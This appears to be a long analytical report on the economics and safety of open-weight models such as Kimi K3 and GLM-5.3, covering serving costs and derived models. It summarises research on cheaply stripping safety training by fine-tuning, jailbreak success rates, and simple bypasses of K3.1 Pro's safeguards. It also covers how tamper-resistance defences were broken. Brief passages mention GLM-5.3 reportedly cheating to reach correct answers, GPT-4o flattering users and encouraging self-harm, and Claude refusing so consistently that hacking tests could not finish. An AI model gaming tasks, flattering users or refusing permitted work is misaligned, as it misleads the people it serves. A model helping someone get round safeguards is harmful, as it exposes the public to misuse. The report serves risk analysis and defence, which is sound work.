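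For efficiency, Moonshot AI recommends a much larger set-up of at least 64 chips joined by very fast connections, though K3 can run on fewer. On a server with eight B300s, the weights take up two-thirds of the memory, which leaves little for users' KV caches. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 similar chips, has about 21 terabytes of memory, and one copy of K3 fills less than a tenth of it. The rack has nine times as many chips as the server but about 26 times as much room for the KV cache, so each chip can serve more people.

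According to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), which uses recent purchase orders, an NVL72 rack costs about $5 million, or $5.7 million once installed. The rack draws up to 140 kilowatts and requires liquid cooling, so it needs a suitable data centre. Running it costs another $240,000 to $410,000 a year.

The table uses the late-November rates of $9.52 per hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. Rates for chips in a rack may differ.

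| Set-up | Memory | Price to buy | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 B200s (two servers) | 3.1 TB | – | $152 |
| 8 B300s (one server) | 2.3 TB | From about $413,000 | $87 |
| 72 GB300s (one rack) | About 21 TB | $5.7 million installed | $781 |

At $781 an hour, renting 72 chips for a year would cost $6.8 million, more than buying the rack. Data Gravity estimates that an owner who keeps the rack busy 80% to 90% of the time pays $2.56 to $2.88 per GPU-hour used. Renting presumably costs so much more because these chips are scarce. Companies able to pay millions of dollars upfront can run K3 far more cheaply than those that rent by the hour.

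### Smaller machines and smaller models

A smaller open-weight model needs far less hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 gigabytes at four bits each. Compressing them to two bits each brings that down to 188 gigabytes, which fits on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory and leaves 68 gigabytes for the KV cache and other software. K3 would still need about 700 gigabytes at two bits each.

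This kind of compression, called quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Two bits allow only four values, compared with sixteen for four bits, so the rounding errors are much larger. Moonshot reduced the damage to K3 by applying the rounding during post-training, which let the model adapt to it. Someone who compresses GLM-5.3 to two bits after training would have to train it again to get the same benefit.

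How much ability a model loses to compression depends on the method and the task. A compressed model may still answer short questions well, but a long programming or hacking task gives small errors more chances to add up. The published scores for GLM-5.3 are therefore a poor guide to how a heavily compressed copy will perform. Desktop memory is also much slower than a B300's, so the model answers slowly and can serve only one or two people at a time. That may not matter to someone who can leave it working overnight.

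Home graphics cards have even less memory, about 32 gigabytes on the largest ordinary ones. That is enough for at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each, and fewer in practice because the KV cache also uses memory. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for such hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

For that to be true in December 2026, a model of this size would have to match the best closed models of December 2025, such as GPT-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, but GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. A developer would have had to match its ability with a model less than a tenth the size in about half a year. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is small enough to fit on a laptop, but that doesn't mean it is as good as GPT-5.2.

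The finding may well still hold for mathematics and short coding problems, but it is more doubtful for work that draws on a lot of knowledge. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the smaller models kept most of its ability at mathematics but lost much more on graduate-level science. A one-year delay is probably too optimistic for general use, although the delay for a particular skill could be shorter.

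### Paying somebody else to run it

Most users don't need to own or rent a server, because inference hosts run open-weight models for them and charge by the token. Hosts can start serving a new model quickly. Moonshot gave some of them early access to K3, including Baseten (*How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*). But Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a small host without any deal also began serving the model on release day, using the public download and free software.

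Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input for K3, $0.30 for input already in its cache, and $15 for output. Three days after the release, competition between hosts had not yet lowered the price. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that no host on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, charged less than $3 for input and $15 for output at that point.

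The cache makes a big difference to the cost of agents, which send the model a growing record of their work at every step. Chen and colleagues recorded coding sessions with a median of 65 turns, each with 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Multiplying the medians gives about 9.2 million input tokens and 29,000 output tokens per session. Without a cache, a session would cost $28 at Moonshot's prices. Moonshot says its cache handles more than 90% of input in coding work. At 90%, the cost falls to about $5.70:

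- $2.50 for cached input
- $2.80 for new input
- $0.40 for output

Open-weight models can be much cheaper than closed ones, but the best ones aren't always cheaper. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones in September 2026. At similar scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the price of a closed one. But according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the open-weight K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

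Running a model privately can cost far more than using a host. vLLM measured K3 on 16 GB300s at 118 tokens per second for a single user. The speed rose to 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model, also free to download, predicts the next few tokens and K3 checks them all at once. At $10.85 per GPU-hour, the 16 chips cost $174 an hour. They produce about 1.3 million tokens in that time at the faster speed, so the user pays roughly $130 per million output tokens. A host can charge $15 because it serves many people at once on the same chips.

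Ornn estimates that self-hosting on rented hardware can cost as little as $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. But that assumes the chips are in use all the time. A bank with thousands of employees might come close to that, but one person could not. The estimate also covers a range of open-weight models, most of them presumably much smaller than K3.

Using a host is cheaper, but it brings back an intermediary that can read requests, keep records, refuse customers and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Users can look for a more permissive host, but they still have to send it their data. A company that rents out whole servers knows who is paying and can switch the machine off, though it normally doesn't see what customers ask the model. Only people who run K3 on their own hardware avoid both kinds of oversight, and they pay the most unless they have enough work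 to keep the chips busy.

### One copy and ten thousand

One running copy of the model is enough for some purposes, such as helping one person with a single piece of research, legitimate or not. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which is low enough that the cost of compute would stop few people.

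Other uses require running many copies of the model at once. A company might want agents to do the work of thousands of programmers, and a criminal group might want to hold conversations with thousands of victims. A free download saves them the cost of training, but they need chips to run each additional copy.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, a server with eight B300 GPUs had room for about 3.25 million tokens of KV cache after loading the weights. Its total output rose with the number of simultaneous coding sessions up to about eight, then stopped rising. Beyond that, the sessions kept pushing one another's data out of the cache, so the share of input the server could reuse fell from a theoretical 95% to less than 10%, and it had to process the rest again.

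At eight sessions per server, a group that wants to run 10,000 agents at the same time needs:

1. 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 servers
2. 1,250 × 8 = 10,000 B300s
3. 10,000 × $10.85 = $108,500 an hour, or about $950 million a year

A cluster of 10,000 older chips could complete K3's main training run in an estimated two to four months, so running the model at this scale would take at least as much hardware as training it.

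Larger set-ups would bring the cost down. If the number of sessions rose in proportion to the memory available for the KV cache, a rack could handle about 200, and 10,000 agents would need 49 racks. Those racks contain about 3,500 chips and would cost nearly $280 million installed. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the chips might reach their processing limit before they ran out of memory. But moving part of the cache to a server's ordinary memory can make room for more sessions, and a smaller model such as GLM-5.3 needs fewer chips. Agents that handle short texts would also be much cheaper to run than these coding agents.

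Even if better software cut the requirement tenfold, the group would still need 1,000 chips and about $95 million a year at the same rental rate. A large company could afford that, but most of the people who can download K3 could not. Using hosts doesn't remove the limit, because the hosts also have to get the chips. A customer who suddenly asked for 10,000 simultaneous sessions would also stand out.

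Compute therefore still limits how much people can do with a released model, though it barely limits who can try one. Better chips and software should loosen this limit, but they will also benefit the companies with the most chips.

### What companies build on downloaded weights

K3's licence lets anyone train the model further and sell the result. The rules for hosts and for displaying the Kimi name also apply to derived models, so a company can't avoid them by fine-tuning K3 and renaming it.

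Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built Tenet on K3. Renting the compute to train K2.5 would have cost Cursor about $15 million, and renting it for K3's pre-training run would have cost Harvey $30 million to $60 million, based on the rental estimates used for other models. Both companies also avoided the larger cost of experiments and staff.

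Developers who train a downloaded model further still have to pay for that training. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. Training all of K3 this way would take 45 terabytes, the memory of at least 156 B300 GPUs, which would rent for about $1.2 million a month. LoRA, a popular shortcut, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It needs little more memory than running the model but may not change the model's abilities as much.

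The software is less of an obstacle than it used to be. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free tools for running the model and training it with reinforcement learning. A company still has to supply the tasks, a reliable way to mark the answers, and the chips. The chips matter because the model attempts each task many times during reinforcement learning, so training involves a great deal of inference.

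K3.1 Pro gives an idea of what further post-training can add to an existing base model. Moonshot AI says the model's extra reinforcement learning covered hundreds of areas of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

Cursor and Harvey don't need to match that effort because each wants a model that is good at one kind of work. Their customers' use of their products can also show where the model fails. A specialized model could plausibly beat a better general model in its own field, at least until the next general model comes out.

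This approach gives a newcomer a competitive product without pre-training, but not a way to build the next frontier model, because post-training works with what the base model has already learned. Moonshot paid for a much larger pre-training run for K3 because its researchers didn't expect better post-training alone to keep them close to the frontier. Cursor and Harvey can repeat their work on the next base model, but only if somebody publishes one.

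K3 can help a newcomer with some of the skilled work of making a new base model. Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on the chips. People who download K3 can use it the same way. They would still need thousands of chips for the training run, and many more for the experiments beforehand.

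## What does it cost to strip safety training, compared with training the model?

Cursor and Harvey used further training to make downloaded models better at coding and legal work. Further training can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and that is far cheaper. In 2024 a researcher did this to Meta's Llama 3 70B for less than $2.50, while renting the chips for that model's main training run would have cost about $14 million. Some open-weight models of 2026 rarely refuse requests, so anyone who wants to misuse them may not need to train them further.

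### Why refusal is cheap to undo

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that models get most of their core knowledge from pre-training. Safety training comes later and is small by comparison. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes safety training as part of fine-tuning.

Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on data that included over 10 million human-annotated examples. At 1,000 tokens each, these examples would total about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the pre-training text, and only some would have concerned safety. Newer models such as K3 get much more post-training, but most of it presumably goes into coding and reasoning.

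Safety training is cheap to strip partly because it mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. A model that refuses to explain how a toxin works still has whatever it learned about toxins. Removing the refusal takes much less training than teaching the model biology.

In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. After very little further training, both models complied with kinds of harmful request that the training had never covered. It seems unlikely that so little training could have taught them all that. Henderson and colleagues conclude that it removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

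Developers sometimes also publish a version of the model without safety training, so there is nothing to strip. Meta, for example, released Llama 3 both before and after fine-tuning.

### How the cost fell

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) estimates that the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov works at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI.

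In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the model's safety training for less than $200, using a single GPU. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests. The altered model refused 0.6%, and its scores on two general tests rose by a point.

A year later Volkov stripped the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, again on one GPU. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

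These experiments are better evidence about how often the models refuse than about how useful their harmful answers are. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, but a model can attempt every request and still answer many of them badly. Volkov judged the quality of the harmful answers only by eye.

Most people who want a stripped model don't have to pay even these amounts, because somebody else has already done the work. Volkov notes that the changes can fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can add to their own copies of the model. A good stripped version of Llama 3 70B was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original. Casper and colleagues write that by 2026, people had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

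### The ratio for Llama 3 and a guess for K3

Meta published the computing time it used to pre-train Llama 3 70B, so for this model the comparison needs little guesswork:

1. Removing the safety training took 45 minutes on one GPU, or 0.75 GPU-hours.
2. Pre-training took 6.4 million GPU-hours.
3. 6.4 million ÷ 0.75 ≈ 8.5 million.

Meta used H100 chips, while Volkov used an older A100, which is about a third as fast. The ratio in operations is therefore probably nearer 25 million to one. In money, the ratio is about 5.8 million to one. At $2.25 an hour, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume, Meta's GPU-hours would cost $14.4 million, compared with Volkov's $2.50.

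Meta's figure can also be used to check the rental estimates for other models. The usual formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Over 6.4 million GPU-hours, that is 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 28% of the chip's maximum. This is within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume.

The cost of removing K3's safety training has to be a guess. Renting two servers with eight B300s each, which would hold the weights with plenty of memory to spare, costs $174 an hour in total. A full day would cost about $4,200 and allow 32 times as long as removal took for Llama 3 70B. K3's main training run cost an estimated $32 million to $63 million, or roughly 7,600 to 15,000 times as much.

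This ratio is much lower than the one for Llama 3, partly because the smallest set-up that can hold K3 is expensive and partly because a day is a generous allowance. Including the cost of Moonshot's experiments would raise it. If the company spent $140 million to $510 million on R&D compute, the ratio would be between 33,000 and 121,000.

For someone deciding whether to strip a model's safety training, the price matters more than how it compares with the cost of training the model. A bill of $4,200 might deter a curious teenager but would be a minor expense for a criminal gang, and neither would decide differently if K3 had cost ten times more to train.

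### What the ratios leave out

The prices above cover computing and, for the $200 experiment, the training examples. They leave out the time of the people who did the work, all of whom knew how to train language models. A beginner would probably waste some money on failed attempts or damage the model. Someone who downloads a finished version needs much less skill.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle with large models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for measuring what happens when a model loses its safeguards. The software could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight H100s, which few individuals own. The largest Llama model has 405 billion, so the researchers had to write separate code and use a compressed copy of the model.

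K3 has about seven times as many parameters as that model, but bigger servers and better software have made removing safety training easier since 2025. A person who strips K3's safety training needs the same class of server to run the model afterwards. At $87 an hour for eight B300s, a few days of use would cost more than the removal.

Stripping can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Dombrowski and colleagues had another AI model judge how well the original and stripped models answered 100 harmless trivia questions. One approach to stripping lowered scores by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while another barely changed the quality of answers. A careless attacker may therefore end up with a worse model, but defenders can't depend on this as a safeguard.

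A fairer comparison might be between the cost of removing safety training and the cost of the safety training alone. Volkov mentions that Meta hired hundreds of people to rate its models' answers, and their wages must have come to far more than $2.50. Henderson and colleagues call for more research on this imbalance. Developers rarely report safety training separately from the rest of post-training, so its cost is hard to estimate.

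### The safety gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. They measured it in five Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

Measuring it directly would require a set of dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. The researchers multiplied two indirect measures instead:

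effective dangerous capability = knowledge × compliance

The researchers measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, so even a safeguarded model seldom refuses them. To measure compliance, the researchers wrote 1,111 openly harmful requests with the help of an AI model (283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks) and recorded the share that a model went along with.

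The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests as released, and with up to 95% after losing their safeguards. Removing the safeguards hardly changed their knowledge. Scores on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% correct for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

The table applies the 5% and 95% limits to both models. Actual compliance varied by model, so the table illustrates the calculation rather than giving exact results.

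| | Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions answered correctly | 55% | 85% |
| Capability with safeguards (5% compliance) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Capability without safeguards (95% compliance) | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The gap grows because the larger model has more knowledge, while its safeguards, when in place, keep compliance down. The table probably understates this growth, because a model with no relevant knowledge would still get about 25% of the four-option questions right by guessing. After a correction for guessing, knowledge rises from 40% to 80%, and the gap doubles from 0.36 to 0.72.

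Anyone who tested only the released versions, with their safeguards intact, would miss this growth, because most scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and complied more often. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models without safeguards before releasing them.

The measure is imperfect because a model that does well on harmless biology questions may do worse on dangerous ones, where the details are harder to find in its training text. The researchers studied only two families of models, neither with safeguards designed to resist removal, and the largest model they tested is far less capable than K3. The pattern probably continues, since newer models know more and refusal has stayed easy to undo, but these experiments can't show how strongly.

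### Models with little to strip

Some of the best open-weight models of 2026 had safeguards so weak that, for certain uses, there was no point in removing them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests that SaferAI, a non-profit, ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

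Refusing nothing can be a reasonable policy for dual-use work. Security teams attack their own systems to find weak points, and a model that refuses their requests is no help. But GLM-5.2 evidently didn't distinguish these users from anyone else.

K3 behaved similarly when UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability in July. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its weak results came from a lack of ability.

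K3.1 Pro refuses far more often. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the safety organisation FAR.AI, asked it directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. With a simple bypass that leaves the weights unchanged, it complied up to 99.4% of the time. The researchers got this result across every kind of threat they tested.

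On requests like these, an attacker would not need to retrain K3.1 Pro, so the $4,200 estimated for K3 would far overstate the attacker's cost. The low rate of compliance with direct requests still stops people who don't look for a workaround, but it probably does little against anyone determined enough to set up a server for a model of this size.

### What stripping cannot add

Removing refusals doesn't give a model new knowledge. The smallest Llama model got about 45% of the biology questions wrong with or without its safeguards. If it complies with 95% of harmful requests, many of its answers will be useless, and some could endanger anyone who follows them.

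*Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy West Point, calls the relevant quantity "uplift", the difference between what the model gives people and what they could put together from ordinary public sources. A confident but wrong answer provides no uplift, and a correct one provides little if a web search would have found the same thing. Compliance rates of 95% or 99.4% therefore measure how often a model answers, and only some of those answers add danger.

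This limit gives developers a reason to weaken the dangerous ability itself as well as train the model to refuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Stripping refusals will not restore whatever ability was removed, but the model's results on AISI's networks suggest that much of its hacking ability remained.

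Stripping safety training leaves a model limited by its underlying capabilities, but this limit protects people less as models improve. In 2023, a stripped Llama 2 could produce offensive text but little expert help, while a stripped copy of a frontier-class model may be able to provide a lot of expert help.

### How closed models compare

Closed models are nearly as easy to break at the first attempt. Henderson and colleagues undid many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, which was less than it cost to strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B a few months later. They also found that screening customers' training data for harmful material was not enough to prevent customers from removing guardrails. They concluded that closed models with a fine-tuning service carried about the same risks as open models.

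That conclusion is reasonable for the cost of removing the safety training, but it gives too little weight to what happens afterwards. The altered GPT-3.5 stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could find and delete it. Lermen and colleagues could have kept their altered Llama 2 permanently, and Meta would have had no way of knowing.

Attackers can also try to trick a closed model without changing it, which people call a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independently of the others, that chance p would satisfy

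1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

which makes p about 7%. An attacker would fail most of the time, and every failure would leave a record that the developer could act on. With a stripped model the attacker can expect an answer to nearly every request, and nobody else sees the failures.

A jailbreak of a closed model can also spread, as stripped weights can, and many people may use it before the developer notices and blocks it. Moonshot can presumably block the K3.1 Pro bypass only on its own service.

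Casper and colleagues give an example of a company taking back a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

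## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

Nobody has yet demonstrated a safeguard that would stop a competent team from restoring a dangerous ability in a frontier-class open-weight model. Leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data has worked best so far. It has made small models much harder to misuse for biological weapons, but it will probably help less against hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

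### What a safeguard has to achieve

Casper and colleagues accept that anyone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only try to make this expensive. Stripping safety training costs from a few dollars to perhaps a few thousand. Ideally, restoring a dangerous ability would cost as much as training an equally capable model from scratch.

That ideal is probably unachievable. A downloaded model can already read, reason and write code, so an attacker only has to teach it whatever is missing. Suppose this took 10 billion tokens of text. Training Kimi K3 on them would take 6 × 104.2 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At $2.25 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation, the middle of the ranges used for other models, that would cost about $16,000. K3's main training run cost an estimated $32 million to $63 million.

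In addition, only one attacker has to pay. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A price of $16,000 would stop most individuals, but only until a professional team paid it and uploaded the result.

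### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to change the finished model more deeply than ordinary safety training does, so that later fine-tuning doesn't bring the harmful behaviour back.

Rosati and colleagues introduced Representation Noising, or RepNoise, in 2024. It changes a model's representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes text. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise. These representations should then contain little information that an attacker could use when fine-tuning the model to produce harmful answers.

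Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), by Tamirisa and colleagues, similarly begins by scrambling the model's representations of text about weapons while preserving those of other text. It then trains the model by repeatedly simulating an attacker's fine-tuning, measuring how much of the weapons knowledge returns, and adjusting the weights so that less returns the next time.

Both methods looked strong in their developers' tests. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, a RepNoise version of Llama 2-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions. TAR's developers attacked their model in 28 ways, mostly variations on fine-tuning, and claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 training steps. (A step is one update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

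Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the developers' own weights, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the fine-tuning examples, which they shuffled. They ran each attack five times with different shuffles. At two of the learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the original Llama 2-Chat. Without shuffling, they got the published result again.

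TAR also failed when researchers repeated its developers' attacks with different random seeds. Other small changes, such as using different fine-tuning software or rewording the test prompt, had similar effects.

An attacker can make five attempts and keep the best one, so a defence that works on average isn't good enough. If each attempt costs $200, five cost $1,000, which is far less than the cost of training a model.

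Qi and colleagues don't rule out tamper resistance, but they want developers to make narrower claims about it, like the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could state how much fine-tuning, and of what kind, a model's safeguards had withstood. But unlike a burglar, who has to work on the safe where it stands, someone who has downloaded a model can take as long as they like.

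A related technique, unlearning, is meant to erase particular knowledge from a trained model. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have found that it often hides the knowledge instead, and have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A model can't be made to reveal knowledge it never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, then a small AI model to check them. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training, though Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents.

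| Safeguard | Model | Further training it reportedly withstood | Reported cost in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | 10,000 harmful examples | Little |
| TAR | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 5,000 steps | More than ten points on a general knowledge test |
| Deep Ignorance | New models, 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens | None observed on unrelated tasks |

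O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier methods they compared it with. But the attack cost only about $31, since training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 14 GPU-hours. Training the whole model on some 550 billion tokens would cost about $58,000. The experiment therefore shows that $31 of computing is not enough to restore the missing knowledge, but the price of restoring it could be anywhere between $31 and $58,000.

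Running the same number of tokens, 300 million, through K3 would cost about $470. For a model of that size, finding the right text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. That many tokens would fill 30,000 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each, and choosing the papers takes some knowledge of the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool that found it. Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject but not its ability to understand a paper about it, so it should protect best against people who don't know what to look for.

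The results also vary with how developers filter. OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. But removing a whole field could make a model much less useful to vaccine researchers, and tests of unrelated abilities won't detect that loss. Nobody knows how well filtering works in much larger models. Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so the few documents that a filter misses might be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove.

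In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues described on Anthropic's alignment blog a way to confine selected abilities to separate modules during pre-training. A developer could leave the virology module out of the public release and offer it to vetted laboratories, so the safeguard could hinder legitimate researchers less. Tse and colleagues caution that this has worked only at small scale.

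### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is about particular organisms and laboratory procedures, and a filter can recognise documents about them. Hacking depends more on a general understanding of how software works. A vulnerability is usually a programming mistake, so the skills that help a model find and fix bugs also help it find weaknesses to attack. If a developer removed every document that could teach these skills, the model would be bad at programming, which is what many customers want it for.

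GLM-5.3 shows how quickly hacking ability can grow without any new pre-training. It solved 130 of the 869 tasks in the ExploitGym test within six hours, while GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, solved 39. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai wrote in the model card, the description published with the weights, that hacking ability developed faster than the company expected as it did more post-training.

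Accounts differ on how deliberate this was. KrASIA reported that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model and that the ability emerged from longer and more varied practice at software development. Axios reported that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Both could be true if hacking exercises were a small part of the training.

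If the exercises mattered, a developer could at least leave them out. Moonshot removed hacking material from the data for K3.1 Pro, and the model still did well on AISI's simulated networks. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so the filtering presumably came too late to affect what K3 had learned. A fairer test would use a large coding model trained from the beginning on data filtered to remove hacking material, but nobody seems to have published such a model.

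### Testing for the worst case

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on security puzzles in a coding environment.

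Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models allowed but did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier, and it published the weights.

The comparison was reassuring partly because other developers had already released strong models, so the marginal risk was small even though gpt-oss-120b had considerable ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of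 the estimate for human experts.

This is still a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. It measures what an attacker could get out of the model, and OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most attackers. But the test used the methods of August 2025, and an attacker can return to the same weights years later with better training methods or outputs from a stronger model to train on. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

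### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking, and planned to use the time for safety evaluations and "security hardening". Meanwhile, selected security partners could test the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

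Some of the benefit went to defenders. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), Z.ai said the model had already found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. But two weeks is a short time to fix them and get people to install the updates. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April, nearly five months before a comparable open-weight model was available. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

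It is unclear what Z.ai changed in the model during the two-week delay. The model card lists many test scores, including the company's own results on hacking, but gives no refusal rates, no results from a version without safeguards and no description of the hardening. Outsiders could test only the finished version, and nobody has published a comparison of the model before and after the delay.

Tests by Anthropic and Irregular, a security company, found that the released GLM-5.3 had little protection against misuse. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. It completed three, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Anthropic's researchers could bypass the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude.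 Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but Irregular's result also suggests that the protection is weak. The model evidently has some safeguards, since Anthropic's researchers had to bypass them.

CAISI had already found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Stronger refusals in GLM-5.3 would have helped mainly on Z.ai's own service and with casual users.

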